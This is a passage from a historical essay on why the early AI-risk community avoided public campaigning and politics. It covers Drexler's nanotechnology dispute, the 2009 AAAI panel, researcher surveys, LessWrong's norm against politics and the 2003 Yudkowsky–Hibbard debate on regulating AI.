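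The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society sympathetic to Drexler, traced the change to the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented mainstream nanotechnology companies. An official had admitted to a reporter that the alliance had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The alliance's president nevertheless mocked the "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" who suspected a plot. A blog post from that month, *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), argued that convenience, rather than a careful comparison of the science, had led government and business to embrace Smalley's view, since nobody had to answer people who feared assemblers if assemblers were impossible.

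Congress still addressed some of the dangers in the same act. It ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines and their release into nature. It also told the federal programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The Singularity Institute was three years old at the time. The National Research Council carried out the review and examined Drexler's proposals after all. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do.

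Drexler's publicity may even have helped nanotechnology get funding. The New Atlantis argued that politicians funded the field because of the revolution he described, not for products like stain-resistant trousers, and quoted a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". If that is right, popular excitement helped the field as a whole while Drexler and his closest allies lost their place in it.

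Members of the AI-risk circle knew about Drexler's fall. In September 2004 Hal Finney, a programmer and long-standing member of the Extropians' discussion list, told the list about a magazine profile that he called a sad article on the decline in Drexler's status (Finney 2004, *Wired article on Drexler*). His message shows that people who also discussed AGI were told about the precedent, but not that anyone changed plans because of it.

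### Cryonics and the lesson about outreach

Luke Muehlhauser later made the most careful attempt to draw a lesson from Drexler's case. He had been MIRI's executive director until 2015, and then joined the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied how young fields had grown, choosing cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of AI. Two of them, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, had grown especially slowly.

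Cryonics is preserving people whom doctors can no longer save at very low temperatures, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time of the study. The closest scientific field is cryobiology, the study of living tissue at low temperatures. According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Professional societies changed their bylaws to keep cryonicists out, and passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged a Californian board overseeing funeral directors to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. Muehlhauser warned that Darwin might be biased.

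Muehlhauser found the same pattern in both fields. Advocates addressed the general public before they had done much scientific work. The attention they received irritated established scientists, who thought their own work deserved it more. Some of these scientists also wrongly believed that the attention had brought the advocates large sums of money. Advocates also spoke dismissively of the neighbouring science, which was their most natural source of recruits and research grants. The established scientists then worked to keep the advocates out.

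The study supports the fear only weakly. Muehlhauser called his findings rough impressions and wrote that he was very uncertain whether these quarrels had slowed either field. Doubts about whether frozen people can ever be revived, or assemblers ever built, might fully explain the slow growth. In both cases the advocates sought publicity and also disparaged researchers in neighbouring fields, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which of the two did the damage. A group that wrote popular books about AI while treating AI researchers with respect might have fared better.

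The same study also contained evidence in favour of publicity. Muehlhauser reported that popular media often help to build an advocacy movement, and that the environmental and animal movements had grown through many small donors. Those movements wanted laws and changes in behaviour, whereas the AI-risk circle mostly wanted scientific talent, so the lesson about irritating scientists may still have been more relevant. But *Nanosystems* did not restore Drexler's reputation, even though it supplied the technical detail that *Engines of Creation* had lacked. This suggests that waiting for good technical work before speaking to the public might not have been enough to protect AI risk's standing among scientists.

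### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

AI researchers soon responded collectively to the popular stories. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members, listed on AAAI's page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, included Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Sebastian Thrun and the philosopher Margaret Boden. According to AAAI, they were to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and consider whether researchers needed guidelines. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

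*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) presented the interim findings that August. One subgroup, on public fears, complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems and opportunities. Panellists were sceptical overall of an intelligence explosion and of a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup proposed outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", to explain why scientists were comfortable and to turn attention to shorter-term challenges. The other two subgroups took up such challenges, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for autonomous systems' mistakes.

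People who wrote about AI risk were disappointed, mainly because the panel had published a conclusion without an argument for it. Horvitz and Selman said the scientists had reasons for comfort but did not give them. One critic thought the exercise was public relations, with its conclusion fixed in advance. Several panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and assess its likelihood, but the subgroup was already proposing to tell people that it was unlikely.

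The critics had a point about the missing argument, but the panel also agreed that research into verifying how complex systems behave was valuable. The scientists also had a reason for scepticism unrelated to publicity, because progress in their field seemed slow to them. Horvitz and Selman reported that AI researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

Selman described the mood more frankly in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel. He recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and that researchers had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This supports the idea that scientists discount a danger when outsiders announce it. But the outsiders were a mixed group. In 2009 the panel had named Ray Kurzweil, who was mostly promising a wonderful future, along with novels and films about rebellious robots. Both would have kept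 reaching the public even if the Singularity Institute had said less.

The panel led Horvitz to set up a longer study of AI's effects, meant to run for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study's roots to the panel.

### Hawking, Musk and the replies of 2014 and 2015

A much harder test came in 2014, when two world-famous people started to warn about AI. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists argued in a newspaper article that people were not taking the risks of superhuman AI seriously enough. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in August that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. If warnings from celebrities turn scientists against a subject,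 the effect should have been visible within a year or two.

Some researchers did respond with scorn. Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people had not even landed on Mars, and that nobody could usefully solve a problem so far ahead. Ng had sat on the AAAI panel, so he was probably stating a view he already held in 2009 more than reacting to Musk.

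The mockery also came from outside science. In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological progress, announced that "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse had won its 2015 Luddite Award, which was decided by an online vote. ITIF named Hawking and Musk among them, although its president said he did not think either man was personally a Luddite. The award shows that a think tank considered the warnings bad for innovation, but it is poor evidence of what AI researchers thought.

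Many researchers were in fact moving towards the subject. Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's three co-authors, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so the warning no longer came only from outsiders. In January 2015 AI researchers met members of the risk circle at a conference in Puerto Rico, and an open letter in favour of safety research attracted thousands of signatures. Selman reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers and attributed it to technical progress, above all that machine perception was finally starting to work. Having co-chaired the sceptical panel, Selman was a fairly good witness to such a change, but he could not have known how many colleagues thought like Ng.

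### What AI researchers told the surveys

Surveys give a broader picture than the remarks of a few well-known people. The research group AI Impacts has run four since 2016, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each time, it asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it did then, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". It defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. This included research on long-term existential risk, but also work on making AI systems easier for people to interpret.

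| Survey taken in | Researchers invited | Replies | Response rate | Wanted "more" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 72% |

The first two samples came from two machine-learning conferences. The third, which AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), widened the pool to six venues, and the fourth, published in September 2026, used the same six. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the analysis covered 1,580 people after the surveyors removed those invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

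These numbers are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of standing. About half of the respondents wanted more safety research in 2016, soon after Hawking's and Musk's warnings and the Luddite Award. The share then rose by 20 percentage points before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public campaigns that followed. It has hardly moved since, but respondents were comparing the desirable level of safety research with the current one. Because society was doing far more of it in 2024 than in 2016, a researcher who answered "more" in both years wanted a larger total in 2024.

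Low response rates leave room for error. If researchers who favoured more safety work were twice as likely as others to reply in 2024, a result of 72 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 56 per cent. For this bias to explain the whole increase since 2016, supporters would need to have been about 2.7 times as likely as other researchers to reply in 2024, and no more likely than others in 2016. That difference seems large, though nobody has measured it. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that small changes in wording can alter the answers considerably.

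Support for safety research also differs from fear of extinction. AI risk has become a respectable subject, but most researchers worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Yet only 46 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83 per cent for the spread of false information. Portfolio also reports a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer in their own words.

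This evidence doesn't show what caused the change. AI Impacts first asked its question in 2016, so answers from before and after the warnings of 2014 can't be compared. AI also improved greatly between the surveys. In 2016 the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. Researchers who expect such machines within their careers have a reason to want safety work regardless of what Musk said. The warnings may have helped bring about the change, or they may have slowed a change that progress in AI would otherwise have caused sooner.

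The contrast with the AAAI panel is clearest in interviews from August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion, as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the companies. In September 2026, prominent researchers publicly backed a former Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

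The surveys and interviews miss the people a loss of standing would have hurt most. AI Impacts invited authors who had published at leading venues, and Field and colleagues chose researchers who were already eminent. A student who wanted to work on AI risk in 2005, heard from a supervisor that it was science fiction and left the field would appear in neither.

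## The rationalist norm against politics

A voter may reject a warning about AI simply because the party she opposes has accepted it. Members of the AI-risk circle were used to thinking about such reactions because many of them debated on LessWrong, which discouraged talk about politics. They justified the rule with the slogan "politics is the mind-killer", the title of an essay by Yudkowsky. The essay is mostly about how to choose examples, but readers gradually turned it into a habit of avoiding politics altogether. Some people later used similar reasoning to argue that AI risk must not become one party's issue.

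### What the essay advises

Yudkowsky wrote *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) for the blog Overcoming Bias, two years before LessWrong opened. He opens by arguing that politics was a matter of life and death for early humans, so people who argue about the minimum wage today use instincts from a time when being on the wrong side could get a person killed. He gave no evidence for this because he thought it was too obvious to need any.

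Yudkowsky's main comparison was between arguments and soldiers. He argued that people who have chosen a side feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. Admitting that an ally has made a bad argument feels like stabbing one of their own soldiers in the back. He thought this could happen even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work, once a question has "a Blue or Green position". The Blues and Greens were rival groups of chariot-racing fans in ancient Constantinople, and his readers used the colours to talk about parties without naming any.

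He took his example from AI research. In a standard problem about rules with exceptions, students are told that all Quakers are pacifists and no Republicans are, and must decide whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist. The example may make a Republican student feel unwelcome in an AI course, and thinking about Nixon may distract the other students from the logic. A puzzle about whether penguins can fly would teach much the same lesson.

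Yudkowsky therefore advised writers making a point about science or reasoning to avoid current politics if they could. Writers making a point about politics could use Louis XVI as an example. Those who had to discuss a current dispute, such as an attempt to ban evolution from schools, should go ahead but avoid blaming a whole party. He called politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality, and he said he did not want the blog to be apolitical. He never told readers not to vote, lobby or campaign, and the essay is not about AI policy.

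### How the advice became a habit

In January 2012 a LessWrong member called thomblake posted *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, which quoted Yudkowsky's remark about not being apolitical and described an "unintentional creep" from the advice's original intent. He proposed that members be free to write about political questions that bore directly on rationality, and that nobody vote such posts down merely for being political. He allowed that the problem might be limited to a few people, himself included, who had taken the message too far.

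One member thought the problem was real. He complained that the ban covered the rivalry between the presidential candidates Newt Gingrich and Mitt Romney, but that a vocal group also wanted to exclude feminism, the purpose of juries, and the choice between democracy and authoritarianism. Others agreed with thomblake about what the essay meant but still preferred the stricter rule. One called the taboo one of the best things about the site. Another was grateful not to know the politics of most regular posters, and a third reported that political discussions at the Melbourne meetups had done more harm than good.

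Some rationalists also worried about who would join. A newcomer who supported the Greens might see a few political threads, conclude that the members were all Blues, and leave. After several years, the membership would lean towards the Blues and stop noticing the Blues' mistakes. People later had a similar fear about AI risk, on a larger scale, that being identified with one side would drive the other side away.

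In the same thread, one defender of the norm made a rare remark about AI legislation. He wrote that members could discuss politics if they really needed to, for instance if Congress were considering a bill to regulate research on Friendly AI, the circle's name for AI with humane goals. His other hypothetical examples included Vladimir Putin promising to make cryonics mandatory for everyone in Russia. So he thought a law on AI would justify suspending the taboo, but he also considered such a law far-fetched.

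*Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021) later attributed the drift to people remembering only the title of Yudkowsky's essay. The post divided the essay into a general claim that politics damages thinking and three pieces of advice about examples and gratuitous insults. Many people had never read the essay or had forgotten the advice. Some took the title to mean "politics == boo", and the site ended up with a vague norm of avoiding the subject. The post left open whether this had been good or bad. A commenter suggested that the slogan had also survived because telling a newcomer that politics kills minds is kinder than telling him that he in particular reasons too badly to discuss it.

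By then LessWrong permitted political posts but kept them off its front page. During the coronavirus pandemic, its moderators made an exception for one writer's weekly updates, which broke the site's guidelines and had included a call to dissolve the World Health Organization. They thought many members lacked good information and that providing it was worth the damage to the norm. Someone who believes AGI could kill everybody has at least as good a reason to ask for an exception. The norm alone is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of open campaigning about AI, although it may have made politics seem distasteful to people who already had other reasons to avoid it.

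### Testing the psychology

Yudkowsky's claim about arguments and soldiers can be tested, and the best-known experiment is in Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, first circulated in September 2013. They wanted to know why Americans keep disagreeing about facts, such as whether the climate is warming, when good evidence is widely available. If people disagree because they don't understand the evidence, those who are good with numbers should disagree less. But people may instead use whatever ability they have to protect their group's beliefs, in which case those who are good with numbers might disagree more.

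Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary study and asked which conclusion the table supported. For some, the table showed how many patients' rashes had got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. For others, it showed how many cities had seen crime rise or fall with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the same numbers sometimes supported the cream or the ban and sometimes counted against it.

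The numbers were chosen to be misleading. Suppose that 300 patients use a cream and 200 of them get better, while 100 patients go without it and 80 get better. The cream seems to do harm, because only 67 per cent of its users improved, compared with 80 per cent of the others. But it looks good if one compares only the counts, because twice as many of its users improved as got worse, and more people improved with it than without it. Participants had to compare proportions to get the right answer, and 59 per cent of them got it wrong.

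People who scored well on a separate test of numerical ability did much better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun ban problem, people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side. The estimated gap between those whose politics matched the right answer and those whose politics didn't was 25 percentage points among participants with low numerical ability and 45 points among those with high ability. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people did the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer was politically unwelcome. However, the estimated 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way.

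The second finding attracted most of the attention and has held up badly. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), found that politics biased people's answers but did not find that it biased numerate people more. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. In an email printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their study had a different number of participants and a different spread of numerical ability and political views. A reply on his Cultural Cognition Project's website (2017) pointed out that the original study had used a large, representative sample.

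Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tried to meet this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough, and tested them on five issues, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numerical ability helped them equally whether it did or not. On gun control, the bias appeared to be concentrated among the less numerate, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues listed one earlier successful replication of the original effect, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

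Clearer information seems to reduce political bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave participants a similar table about whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. Explaining the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. In this case, at least, many people accepted an unwelcome conclusion once it was easy to see.

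Yudkowsky was therefore right that taking sides distorts how people judge evidence, but his description of sensible people turning into "slogan-chanting zombies" was far too strong. If clever people were the most partisan, the engineers and officials whom the circle most wanted to persuade would have been the most likely to split once AI had a party label. The numeracy effect is weak, however, and the later experiments give little reason to expect such a pattern. Those experiments all concern issues that already divided the parties or the left and right, so we can't learn from them how a nonpartisan issue becomes partisan.

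### From a rule about discussion to a rule about strategy

A political question becomes politicized when people's positions on it come to signal which party they support. Fire services are political because governments fund them and pass laws about them, but an American's view on whether fire engines should be public reveals little about how she votes. Asking Congress for a law on AI would have made AI political, but it would have politicized AI only if one party had come to treat support for the law as a test of loyalty.

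The argument for keeping AI risk out of party politics depends on that second change. If a Democratic senator had introduced a bill in 2010 to make AGI projects disclose their work, most Republicans would have had no opinion on AGI but some reason to deny a rival a success. Conservative broadcasters might then have mocked the bill, and their listeners might have concluded that worrying about AI was something Democrats did. After that, a safety law could have passed only when Democrats were in power, and would have been at risk whenever they lost.

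Kahan and colleagues explain why such a division might last. One voter's opinion about global warming has no effect on the temperature, so she loses nothing by being wrong, but she may lose friends, standing or even work by disagreeing with people around her. The same would be true of AI. An ordinary voter's beliefs about AGI have almost no effect on whether anyone builds it safely, so being wrong would give her very little reason to change a belief that had come to show which group she belonged to.

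But they also wrote that very few factual questions reach this stage. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones cause cancer. The political scientist Hans Noel, however, said in *Could robots make us even more polarized?* (2017), an article by the news site Axios, that new issues usually get drawn into partisan debates "or else they remain unexciting to everyone". The two views are compatible, because Kahan was counting all factual questions, most of which nobody campaigns about, and Noel was talking about issues that excite people, which is what a campaign about human extinction would have tried to do.

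Kahan told Axios that AI was a "wild card" and not something to worry about at the moment. He had found slightly more concern about AI among conservatives, which is some evidence that fear of AI was not naturally a left-wing cause, even though the people most likely to ask for new regulation were on the left.

Few texts from before 2015 explicitly apply this argument to AI. In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky feared hostile audiences in general, not one party adopting his cause. In a LessWrong discussion from around 2012, a member worried that estimates of AI risk might be turning into a "tribalized belief category", because arguments about them had become unusually rude. The tribes were LessWrong members and their critics. A clear version about political parties appeared only in early 2020, just after Andrew Yang dropped out of the Democratic presidential primary. An online commenter suggested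 that if Yang had won the nomination, Donald Trump might have taken the opposite position on AI and made his supporters sceptical of the risk.

Readers can therefore easily read too much into the early slogan. There is much better evidence that people in the circle wanted to keep politics out of their conversations than that they had decided, at the time, to keep AI risk out of politics. Many of them probably did dislike partisan politics, and would have accepted the argument if someone had put it to them.

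### The climate analogy

People who make the strategic argument usually point to climate change, which became a partisan issue even though it threatens Republicans and Democrats alike. Republican presidential candidates George H. W. Bush and John McCain both campaigned on addressing it, Bush promising in 1988 to act against the greenhouse effect and McCain proposing a cap on emissions in 2008. But in 2022 Congress passed its largest climate law without a Republican vote, and three years later a Republican majority repealed much of it.

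Experiments on bias give some support to the comparison. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy, Need for Cognition, and the Dark Factor of Personality* (2024) found that people judged evidence about climate change in line with their existing attitudes, but could not determine whether numerical ability weakened or strengthened this tendency. Earlier surveys cited by Kahan and colleagues had found that Americans who understood science best were the most divided on climate change. On LessWrong, *Only You Can Prevent Your Mind From Getting Killed By Politics* (2013) used a parable to warn readers against treating a factual remark from a suspected Blue as an attack on the Greens. Discussions of global warming on the site had partly inspired it, so the taboo on politics had not stopped members from looking for signs of each other's allegiances.

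*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) uses the climate example to argue for a limited kind of restraint. It accepts that people who want to prevent human extinction have to engage in politics for that purpose, but argues that they should avoid "hobby politics", such as attaching their views on immigration, feminism or the Middle East to the same campaign, because each extra opinion makes them less credible to people who might otherwise agree about AI. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's original advice than to the broad taboo, since a campaigner can follow it and still write to every member of Congress.

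The analogy is weaker as an argument for silence. It is unclear how much the warnings themselves divided the parties over climate. The most famous person giving them was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, which may have put Republicans off. But cutting emissions also threatened the profits of oil and coal companies, and some of them paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science, as tobacco companies had done from the 1950s. They would have had the same motive if the spokesmen had been better chosen. In the 2000s no company was earning money from AGI, so no comparable industry had profits to protect, and by 2020 the largest AI companies were publicly acknowledging safety concerns. Someone could reasonably have concluded that the best time to ask for limits was before such an industry existed.

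The risk of politicization would justify silence only if the issue could make similar progress without voters, or if a better opportunity to speak were likely to come later. If climate scientists had kept their findings among themselves, the subject might have stayed free of party conflict, but governments would have had little reason to cut emissions. Even a climate law that the next government weakens can do some good, for example by paying for factories and power stations that outlast it.

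### Choosing an AI's values is already political

Some LessWrong members argued that people who wanted to build a Friendly AI could not avoid politics, however carefully they chose their examples. One found it strange that the forum could discuss morality and "Taking Over The World" yet expect to avoid political controversy. He pointed out that a powerful AI would probably reduce the income and status of every politician in office, left or right.

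His harder example was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. To carry it out, someone would have to measure what people value and decide how much weight to give each person's values, which would require something like a voting system. If the AI also had to trade one group's wishes against another's, it would be making the kind of decision legislatures make about budgets, and people could not tell how it made those decisions just from hearing it called friendly.

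The discussion of *why politics are important to less wrong* contains the usual defence of the norm. One member argued that the Friendliness problem is how to communicate any values at all to an AI and keep them stable. He expected that an AI told to do whatever Queen Elizabeth II wanted would produce a perfectly acceptable society, provided it understood her wish for a more peaceful world and did not just flood her brain with dopamine. On this view, researchers could work on the technical problem without agreeing on who should give the orders. Another member replied by asking whether he meant the Queen as she was in 2013 or as she would be after the power had gone to her head.

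The defence works while researchers are still looking for a method, since a machine that ignores its instructions is dangerous whoever wrote them. It fails once somebody has a working method and intends to use it, because a small group would then be choosing goals for a machine that might govern everyone. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard saw contempt for democracy in the circle's attitude to such decisions. A LessWrong member made the more practical objection that the whole world would not listen to the Singularity Institute just because it had a Friendly AI.

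Some members ignored politicians for a simpler reason, because they expected them to be too slow to matter. In reply to the argument about coherent extrapolated volition, one wrote that political conflicts develop on a human timescale or slower, while AI would soon be changing too fast for parties to follow. He expected legislatures to have about as much influence over AI as the record industry had when it tried to stop online music sharing. He also thought people could discuss AI more sensibly while the parties had no interest in it. Someone who reasoned this way would have avoided Congress even if he had been sure that a campaign would cause no backlash.

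## The fear that campaigning would produce unworkable regulation

Even a warning about AI that won over scientists and both parties could do harm if it led to a bad law. Yudkowsky set out this fear in detail in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and gave a plus to "selective support", meaning picking the technology one likes best and trying to speed it up. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin attacked the chapter in 2003, and Yudkowsky challenged him to name a single regulation that would help.

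### Why Yudkowsky opposed both policies

Yudkowsky accepted that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, and cited a list on which Bostrom ranked it fourth among eleven possible sudden disasters. He therefore had to explain why he would not welcome a delay. He argued that computing power would keep growing whatever happened to AI research. With more computing power, researchers can build an AI with less understanding, but making it friendly takes as much understanding as before.

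He pictured the intelligence needed to build AI as a line that starts far above human ability and slowly sinks towards a row of peaks, which represent the best AI projects. The project whose peak the line touches first succeeds. If that happens early, the winners will be exceptionally able people, who have a fair chance of solving the safety problem too. If politicians hold those people back while chips improve, the line will keep sinking until "any good hacker" can build an AI, and eventually one might arise by accident.

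This argument assumes that the ban doesn't restrict chips and that nobody uses the extra years to work on safety. Yudkowsky did expect a ban to cripple academic work on Friendly AI along with everything else. Much of his objection would not apply to a law that restricted chips, or to one that funded safety research while holding back other work.

Yudkowsky also objected to regulation because he thought legislators would choose the wrong rules. Almost every proposal he had heard treated AI as a creature that would want to dominate people and had to be restrained, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Each required some supposedly unbreakable design feature. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would have no natural desire to dominate, and that if it ever stopped wanting to be friendly, no restraint would hold it. But compulsory restraints sound reassuring, so he expected a committee to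 prefer them and predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

Even a correct theory of safety would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could check whether a self-replicating machine encrypts its own blueprint, a measure the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended, but they could hardly check whether programmers had fooled themselves about the moral reasons they were teaching an AI. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, or code made of largely independent parts. Programmers who don't understand the idea can obey such a law only by writing code that looks modular.

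He was just as doubtful about a review board of eminent scientists. A board could help if at least one leading project was even less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the others. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects, with informal pressure from people able to judge their work. This is the weakest part of the chapter, because a team clever enough to solve the safety problem may still not work on it.

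Like many of Joy's other critics, Yudkowsky thought the world would never unite behind relinquishment. He wrote that if it could, ending world hunger would be a lot easier. He wanted people to persuade the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, as a test, before they claimed they could halt progress in computing. At most, he expected the United States and most other countries to ban AI. Growing computing power would then put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, later of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement.

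Yudkowsky blamed the appeal of relinquishment on panic. Someone who finds every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may prefer a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk, with a 5 per cent chance of facing none, to the certainty of facing a 20 per cent risk. Yet the first option carries a total risk of 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.9), more than four times as high. He made these numbers up, so they illustrate how a frightened public could choose badly but are not evidence that relinquishment would be a bad choice.

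He thought a campaign that changed no laws could still do damage, because the public would see Friendly AI as "tarred with the same brush" as every other kind. He conceded that a panic might hamper careless projects more than careful ones. Selective support had the practical advantage that it could start working before its supporters had any political power.

### Hibbard's case for a public movement

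Hibbard (2003) posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to the SL4 and AGI mailing lists on 9 May 2003. He argued that the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental error by ignoring politics. Researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their work or read it in public journals. The dangerous AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, and the owners of those computers would decide what the AIs valued, with corporations choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power. Hibbard believed that only a strong public movement, working through elected governments and a regulatory agency, could force them to protect everyone else, as earlier movements had done with unsafe cars and pollution.

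Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in the email thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He thought that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. If a company told an AI to maximise profit, the AI would do something its owners had never intended, and they would die with everyone else rather than get rich at other people's expense. He therefore said that people who fought over an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

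A company that might kill everyone by accident needs restraining at least as much as a greedy one. Yudkowsky replied that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. That is a good reason to doubt that a rule could make an incompetent team competent, but a government might still be able to stop that team from building an AI at all.

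The two men disagreed about AI as much as about government. Yudkowsky feared an intelligence explosion so rapid that nobody would have time to react. He conceded that if AI developed more slowly, with effects that officials could understand and voters could dispute, he might dismiss it as ordinary politics. Hibbard expected slower progress. He thought that the first intelligent machines were probably decades away, and that they would then take years or decades more to far surpass people.

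Hibbard wrote on 26 May that regulation at that stage would be "counter-productive", because no project was anywhere near real intelligence. So neither man wanted Congress to pass a law in 2003. Hibbard wanted a movement that would be ready when machines began to frighten people. He thought the public would then insist on a law whatever researchers preferred, leaving only a choice between regulating AI and trying to prohibit it.

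### What Congress heard

Hibbard had already seen some resistance on SL4 to regulation, in a discussion of testimony before what he called Congressman Brad Sherman's committee. He probably meant the 9 April hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Sherman, a California Democrat, was a member of the committee, not its chairman. He told the witnesses that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe", and asked how long it would be before some form of nanotechnology produced an intelligence greater than any human's.

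Ray Kurzweil said 26 years, the chemist Vicki Colvin said 45, and Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, said 25 to 30. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, hoped it would never happen. He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that its money might help create a successor to the human species. Peterson was surprised that a member of Congress had raised the subject at all.

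The committee showed little interest in hasty rules. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, complained that advisory panels on the social effects of nanotechnology would inject bureaucracy into science and give a platform to "nuts". Kurzweil also worried about undue regulation but wanted plenty of open debate, which he hoped would prevent a breakdown like the one over genetically modified food in Europe. Sherman and a colleague then asked for 5 per cent of the research money to be spent studying social and ethical questions, but the committee voted that down, as reported in The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003).

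In early May, less than a week before Hibbard's critique, Yudkowsky was on the programme of a Foresight Institute gathering with the one congressman who was openly asking about superhuman intelligence. There is no sign that the gathering changed Yudkowsky's opinion of legislators. Later that month he wrote that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and he thought this made it dangerous.

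### The challenge and the draft rule

Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter had yet managed to do so. Hibbard attempted an answer on 29 May, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, law or police work.

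His draft covered any machine that could learn and perform at least *N* mathematical operations a second. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵. Such a machine's only initial goal had to be human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would use that program's output as its reward. People could apply for exemptions for harmless learning systems above the limit.

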